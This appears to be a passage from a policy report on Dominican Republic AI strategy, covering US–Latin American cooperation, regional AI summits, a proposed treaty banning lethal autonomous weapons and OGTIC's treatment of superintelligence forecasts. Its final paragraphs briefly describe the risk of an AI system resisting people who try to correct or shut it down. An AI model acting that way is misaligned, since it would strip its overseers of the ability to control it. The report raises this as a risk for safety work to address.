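Castro Quiles cites House Resolution 649, *Calling on the United States to champion a regional artificial intelligence strategy* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). Espaillat, a Dominican-born Democrat from New York, introduced it in August 2023. He wanted the House to urge a regional AI strategy for the Americas and declare an international agreement on automated systems a strategic priority. He also proposed that US development agencies pay for AI research, education and infrastructure across the hemisphere, and that the US government work more closely with the Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank.

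A simple House resolution expresses the opinion of one chamber and does not become law, so adopting this one would not have required any agency to spend money. The House referred it to two committees on the day Espaillat introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *HRes 649* (2023) lists no later action. The resolution lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Espaillat introduced a resolution with the same title, House Resolution 836, on 28 October 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Calling on the United States to champion a regional artificial intelligence strategy*, 2025). LegiScan's *US HR836* lists it as pending in the Foreign Affairs Committee. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless the House acts first, which looks unlikely.

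GENIA's letter and the 2023 resolution contain an almost identical sentence, in which the hemisphere's diversity "sets it apart as a prime resource for AI development and research". The letter came later, so Castro Quiles probably borrowed the sentence. GENIA might have helped with the resolution, but there is no evidence that it did. Neither the resolution nor the op-ed by Espaillat and Pierre-Louis mentions the company.

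### Regional autonomy and US influence

GENIA's letter is meant to extend US influence, while the ENIA is meant to achieve technological sovereignty. These aims are compatible if sovereignty means capability. OGTIC objects to *excessive* dependence and does not propose that the country build everything itself. The fourth pillar has no budget of its own, and the development funding Espaillat wants would pay for much of what the pillar lacks. Technical standards are another reason to cooperate. American companies will sell AI in Latin America whatever its governments decide, and many follow NIST's guidance. A Dominican expert who persuaded NIST to test systems on Caribbean Spanish might do more for Dominican users than a national law that foreign suppliers could ignore.

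The case against is that the two sides disagree about who should lead, and that a partner whose job is to extend another country's influence is not independent of it. Espaillat's resolution presents cooperation as essential to continued US leadership in technology, and in the op-ed he and Pierre-Louis argue that it would strengthen America's lead in the AI race. OGTIC, writing about intellectual property and AI, wants the Dominican Republic to have a leading role in global governance that is independent of the "grandes centros de poder" (great centres of power).

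The documents also use similar terms for different problems. Espaillat warns of "digital colonialism", in which a few nations outside the Western Hemisphere develop and control most of the AI that people in the hemisphere use. OGTIC uses "colonización digital" to mean that large technology companies extract users' data and give little in return. Espaillat's definition excludes American companies, including several of the largest, which OGTIC's covers.

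Some governments and scholars prefer what LatinAmerican Post calls digital non-alignment, in which countries use common standards and several suppliers to draw on both American and Chinese technology. The publication describes a deliberate mix of American, Chinese and regional providers around LATAM-GPT. The European Union has also offered itself as a "predictable and reliable partner", in the words of EEAS's *EU-LAC Digital Alliance*. Using several suppliers costs more and makes systems harder to connect, but it lets a government refuse bad terms.

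On balance, working with the United States on training and standards is compatible with the ENIA, but accepting US leadership as the goal is not. A practical test is whether the Dominican government could still reject an American supplier or support a rule that Washington opposed, which GENIA's letter does not address. García Periche's launch remark is compatible with either position, because it gives a reason to help write the rules but does not specify with whom. The University of Oxford biography lists both research on Latin American integration and membership of a US State Department programme, so García Periche seems to see no contradiction in doing both. That is reasonable, since joining a programme does not mean accepting its sponsor's foreign policy.

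### What Latin American governments have done together

Latin American governments have cooperated mainly through ministerial summits, adopting declarations in Santiago in 2023, in Cartagena and Montevideo in 2024, and in Santo Domingo in June 2026. Seventeen countries signed the Cartagena text (OECD, *Cartagena de Indias Declaration*, 2026). The Dominican delegation there included Bartolomé Pujals, then director of OGTIC (Dominican Republic Live, *Mescyt highlights DR advances in AI at summit*). Twenty countries then unanimously chose the Dominican Republic to host the third summit in the series on AI ethics (Diario Digital, *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional*, 2024).

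This part of the fourth pillar has the clearest results. OGTIC promised to take an active part in regional forums on AI ethics, and within three years the country hosted one. The summit fits García Periche's idea of the country as a regional player, though there is no evidence that García Periche had a role in it.

More than 20 countries approved the Santo Domingo Declaration. SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) describes a roadmap for 2026–2027 that covers regulation, work, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure. The governments agreed to set up a group of disinformation specialists, prepare an open course on AI skills and meet every year. They also made an existing working group permanent to coordinate and monitor the plan. It will do some of the coordination that OGTIC had intended for CLIC, but it is not a research agency.

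A lighter structure may be better. At a conference with the European Union, Latin American and Caribbean governments asked for stronger links between their existing regional AI agendas, according to the EEAS. LATAM 4.0 and CLIC would have added two more agendas to connect.

Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning in Uruguay who did not attend the summit, told SciDev.Net that regional agreements are fundamental because AI is a "geopolitical issue". García Periche made a similar argument at the launch. But Lecumberry also pointed out that the declaration does not contain the word "sovereignty", although the Dominican government hosted the summit and sovereignty is one of the ENIA's three objectives. This is probably because governments with different ties to Washington and Beijing can agree on disinformation more easily than on whose technology to avoid.

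Civil society groups were more direct. At a preparatory meeting for a side event, Adriana Baravalle of Universidad Austral argued that countries without sovereignty over their data and infrastructure remain subordinate in the global digital economy (Globethics, *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). The side event was meant to prepare a regional position paper for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened on 6 July 2026, ten days after the summit ended. The paper represents civil society and universities, so it commits no government to a common position.

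Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, told SciDev.Net that the most important measure of the roadmap is how many countries turn its commitments into policy. Governments can check this at the annual summits before the roadmap ends in 2027.

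## The proposed ban on autonomous weapons and other AI risks

García Periche's clearest first-person position is support for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In the University of Oxford biography, García Periche writes of leading "IA por la Vida", an initiative for a Latin American treaty to ban these weapons, on the principle that "no machine should have the final decision about who lives or dies". García Periche wants the initiative to make the region a pioneer of AI that improves life rather than automates killing.

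There is little other information on the campaign, and no draft treaty, list of signatories or record of a public event is readily available to show how far it has got. It may have consisted of private talks with diplomats or never have gone beyond an announcement. The biography is good evidence of García Periche's own view, but it does not show that anyone else has joined the campaign.

### What the principle would forbid

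Gutiérrez (2026), in *Décimotercera mesa de trabajo multiactor sobre regulación de inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, records a meeting in Bogotá at which Lutiana Valadares Fernandes Barbosa, a Brazilian public defender and researcher at Georgetown University, divided weapons into four levels of autonomy:

- **Automated** weapons give pre-programmed, predictable responses.
- **Semi-autonomous** weapons can select a target but need a person's authorisation to attack.
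- **Supervised autonomous** weapons select and attack targets without authorisation, while a person watches and can intervene.
- **Fully autonomous** weapons attack without authorisation, supervision or intervention.

García Periche's principle clearly allows semi-autonomous weapons and forbids fully autonomous ones that target people. It is less clear about supervised weapons. If a swarm of drones attacks within seconds, a supervisor who reacts too late has in effect let the machines decide. Some missile defences also work this way, but they target missiles, so a rule about "who lives or dies" would probably not cover them.

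Requiring a person's approval doesn't solve everything either. Participants in Bogotá warned that an operator who doesn't understand the system will follow the algorithm's suggestion and take all the blame without having had a real choice. A treaty would therefore need to specify how much time, information and training the operator must have.

Valadares argues that deciding to take a life requires a moral judgement that only a human can make. On this view, it wouldn't matter if a machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier. Someone who cares mainly about the number of civilian deaths would want to compare the error rates first.

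Her legal arguments depend more on the technology. Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. Valadares doubts that software can do this in a city where combatants dress as civilians. Better software could weaken that objection, but it would not resolve her worry that a commander, an operator, a programmer and a company may all contribute to an unlawful killing without any of them clearly being to blame.

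### The ban in the national strategy

In objective 1.2.5 of the ENIA, OGTIC promises a domestic ban on the use of AI as a weapon of war, "especially autonomous weapons", and a Latin American treaty to the same effect. The action plan appears to make the foreign ministry responsible for the treaty, with a 2024 deadline.

This is the closest match between the ENIA and García Periche's own statements, though the biography is undated, so it is unclear whether the campaign or the objective came first. The wording also differs, since "AI as a weapon of war" could cover software that only proposes targets to an officer, which García Periche's principle would allow.

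Neither part of the objective has a visible result. Juan David Gutiérrez, the professor who wrote the record of the May 2026 Bogotá meeting, said there that Colombia was the only Latin American country with a bill specifically on autonomous weapons. If he was right, the Dominican government had not yet sent such a bill to its Congress.

### The comparison with the Treaty of Tlatelolco

OGTIC models the proposed ban on the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone. All 33 countries of the region have joined it. Africa has a similar treaty, the Treaty of Pelindaba, in force since 2009, as do the South Pacific, Southeast Asia and Central Asia. OGTIC is therefore wrong to write that Latin America is the only continent with a complete treaty against developing nuclear weapons. Latin America was the first populated region to agree on one, and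 this supports OGTIC's proposal better because other regions followed.

The argument from the region's record on disarmament predates the ENIA. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots made it in *Los riesgos de las armas autónomas* (2020), which cites Latin American countries' part in negotiating two global treaties, one against cluster munitions and one against nuclear weapons. García Periche's biography does not mention Tlatelolco.

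The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on verification. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, scarce materials that international inspectors can measure. A participant in Bogotá said that "100 lines of code" sent by email could amount to an autonomous system. That is an exaggeration, since the code would still need a drone, sensors and usually a trained model. But two drones may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval, and their owner could change that after the inspector left.

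A ban could still work without nuclear-style inspections. Governments could test weapons before buying them, keep records of who authorised each attack, and investigate incidents. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines relies largely on its members' own reports, and it is probably a better model for verification than Tlatelolco.

Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and Tlatelolco allows them. However, the fuel for most power stations is far less enriched than the uranium in a bomb, so inspectors can measure enrichment. No similar threshold separates software that finds people for a rescue team from software that finds them for an attack. A treaty would have to prohibit a use rather than a technology, and cover companies as well as armies. One participant in Bogotá said the "blind spot" of Colombia's bill was civilian firms that develop or import profiling and targeting systems.

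Countries outside the region are another difficulty. All five recognised nuclear powers have ratified a protocol to Tlatelolco in which they promise not to use nuclear weapons against its members. A similar promise on autonomous weapons looks unlikely for now. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published in August 2026 by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes both the United States and China as abandoning initiatives to limit AI warfare.

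Armed groups would pose a new problem, since no cartel could build a nuclear bomb. Fundación Carolina (2026), a Spanish foundation, lists Mexican cartels' use of drones among the ways criminal groups could benefit from the technology. A treaty would not bind the cartels, but it could require governments to criminalize these weapons and control the sale of components.

### The case for a regional treaty

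Despite these problems, there is a good case for acting as a region. Several participants in Bogotá feared that Colombia would be at a disadvantage if it banned autonomous weapons and its neighbours did not, and someone mentioned a possible conflict with Peru. A treaty that binds both countries can at least reduce this problem, which a national ban can't solve.

Giving up a weapon is also easier before armies depend on it. Latin American governments had no nuclear arsenals to dismantle in 1967, and few of them seem to rely on autonomous weapons today. A treaty would give other regions a definition of these weapons to copy, which matters because disagreement over the definition is, according to Valadares, an obstacle to regulation.

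In an August 2026 advocacy paper (ICRC (2026)), the International Committee of the Red Cross aims to stop only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons. A similar regional treaty could prohibit weapons that target people and restrict the rest. It would satisfy most of García Periche's principle and, because it is narrower, would probably attract more governments than OGTIC's ban on AI as a weapon of war.

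### Action in the region

Latin American governments had taken up the issue before the ENIA. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, reports that Costa Rica's government and the local NGO FUNPADEM hosted the region's first intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons in February 2023. Moyes (2023), in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, reports that 33 states issued the resulting Belén Communiqué. That is every country in the region, so the Dominican Republic was presumably one of them.

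The communiqué commits governments to work for the urgent negotiation of an international legal instrument but sets no timetable. OGTIC's regional treaty would be an additional step. Moyes thinks the meeting mattered partly because it brought in Caribbean states that have no seat in the main UN talks.

Colombia's bill, 368/2025C, would ban lethal autonomous weapons and allow semi-autonomous ones only under meaningful human control, above all when identifying a target and deciding to attack it. It would also criminalise making the banned weapons. Alejandro Toro, who co-authored the bill, argues that a country that has banned anti-personnel mines has even more reason to ban systems that can decide to kill. Critics in Bogotá objected that the defence ministry, a potential user, would write most of the detailed rules. It is unclear whether the bill is still before Congress. In Brazil, a general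 AI bill, 2338/2023, would also ban autonomous weapons.

### The UN votes and the Dominican position

The UN General Assembly has supported action on autonomous weapons by large majorities. It adopted its first resolution in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. A second passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee on 29 October 2026 to move to negotiations. The United States, which had not voted against the 2024 resolution, opposed this one, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

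The Dominican Republic has been less prominent on this issue than the ENIA suggests. In a 2024 report on autonomous weapons, the UN Secretary-General lists it among 22 mostly Latin American countries that sent a joint reply. But it was not among the 21 original sponsors of the UN General Assembly draft resolution *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2025), although Brazil, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela were. It may have added its name later.

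In the government's 2025 speech to the committee, *Intervención de la República Dominicana ante la Primera Comisión*, the delegate praises the agreement with NVIDIA at some length and mentions autonomous weapons once, in a list of technologies that countries should address within a multilateral framework. The delegate discusses the ENIA but does not call for a ban or a regional treaty. This doesn't prove that the government has dropped objective 1.2.5, but if it were actively promoting the treaty, its delegate would probably have mentioned it.

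### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which members can add protocols on particular weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal. Its most recent protocol dates from 2003.

Latin American diplomats were central to the latest attempt. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028. Brazil, Mexico and Panama belonged to a group of seven countries that wanted a draft in 2027.

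The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a weaker result. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, attributes this to Russian objections. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most governments favoured a binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Governments agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus, but it may carry no legal obligations.

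This was still progress, since governments had talked for more than a decade without agreeing to draft rules. But Russia or the United States can now block a binding text at the end of the process instead of at the start. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests how many governments a voluntary instrument would disappoint.

The outcome strengthens the case for García Periche's proposal, because a regional treaty would need neither Russian nor American consent. However, the most active Latin American governments have put their effort into a global treaty, which they could also pursue through the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. A regional text would be most useful as a draft for the global treaty, but work on it could take diplomats away from the global negotiations.

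### Other risks in the strategy

In the ENIA's introduction, OGTIC also warns of digital colonisation, loss of privacy, election manipulation and algorithmic bias. The worry about digital colonisation helps to explain why the strategy emphasises keeping data in the region.

The response on privacy is the most developed. OGTIC wants to revise the data protection law so that people can see, correct, restrict or delete their data, and receive compensation for violations. It also wants organisations to collect only the data they need, and a body or officer to enforce the law.

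OGTIC is worried about mass-produced fake news and hacking in elections. It proposes rules requiring online platforms to detect and remove disinformation, hate speech and impersonation. But a government that decides what counts as disinformation can use that power against its critics. OGTIC refers to democratic values but doesn't propose an independent body to decide disputed cases.

OGTIC, a government office, defines bias as systematic, repeated errors that produce unfair results, such as discrimination against one group, and attributes it to the design of algorithms or the use of data. It proposes including representativeness and social inclusion in the design of AI systems. García Periche's company, GENIA, expresses the same concern about bias in its letter to NIST.

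### Superintelligence and the expert survey

OGTIC goes further than many governments did in 2023 by discussing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses humans in all cognitive activities. It uses "strong AI" as a synonym, though that term more often means human-level AI or a machine with a mind. It cites a University of Oxford study for the claim that 50 per cent of AI experts expect superintelligence by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075.

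The figures match a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013, but OGTIC misreports both what the dates refer to and what the percentages mean. The dates were for *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The percentages were probabilities rather than shares of experts, with the median respondent giving a 50 per cent chance of such a machine by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

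Müller and Bostrom asked separately about superintelligence, and the median answer was a 75 per cent chance that it would follow within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. Respondents also put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at roughly one in three. OGTIC omits this figure, although it is discussing risks. The ENIA's references do not include the paper but do include a web page that summarises expert forecasts, so OGTIC may have taken the figures from that page.

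OGTIC adds that a growing number of experts think strong AI could arrive by the end of this decade. It then describes the March 2023 open letter in which technology leaders and scientists called for pausing the training of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. OGTIC neither endorses nor rejects the pause. It proposes international cooperation to make developers more aware of ethics, avoid bias and include more groups in the design of AI.

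Representative data can make a system fairer, but it doesn't help people correct or shut down a system that resists them. Researchers call this danger "loss of control", and they call the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend "alignment". A small country could help, for example, by supporting international safety testing or by requiring evidence of such tests before the state buys an advanced system.

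Neither García Periche's Oxford biography nor the reported remark at the ENIA's launch addresses loss of control or alignment. Both texts are short, and García Periche may have discussed these topics elsewhere, so the omission does not show what he thinks about them. The principle behind "IA por la Vida" does not show this either, because it would forbid a weapon that followed its commander's intentions perfectly as well as one that escaped human control.
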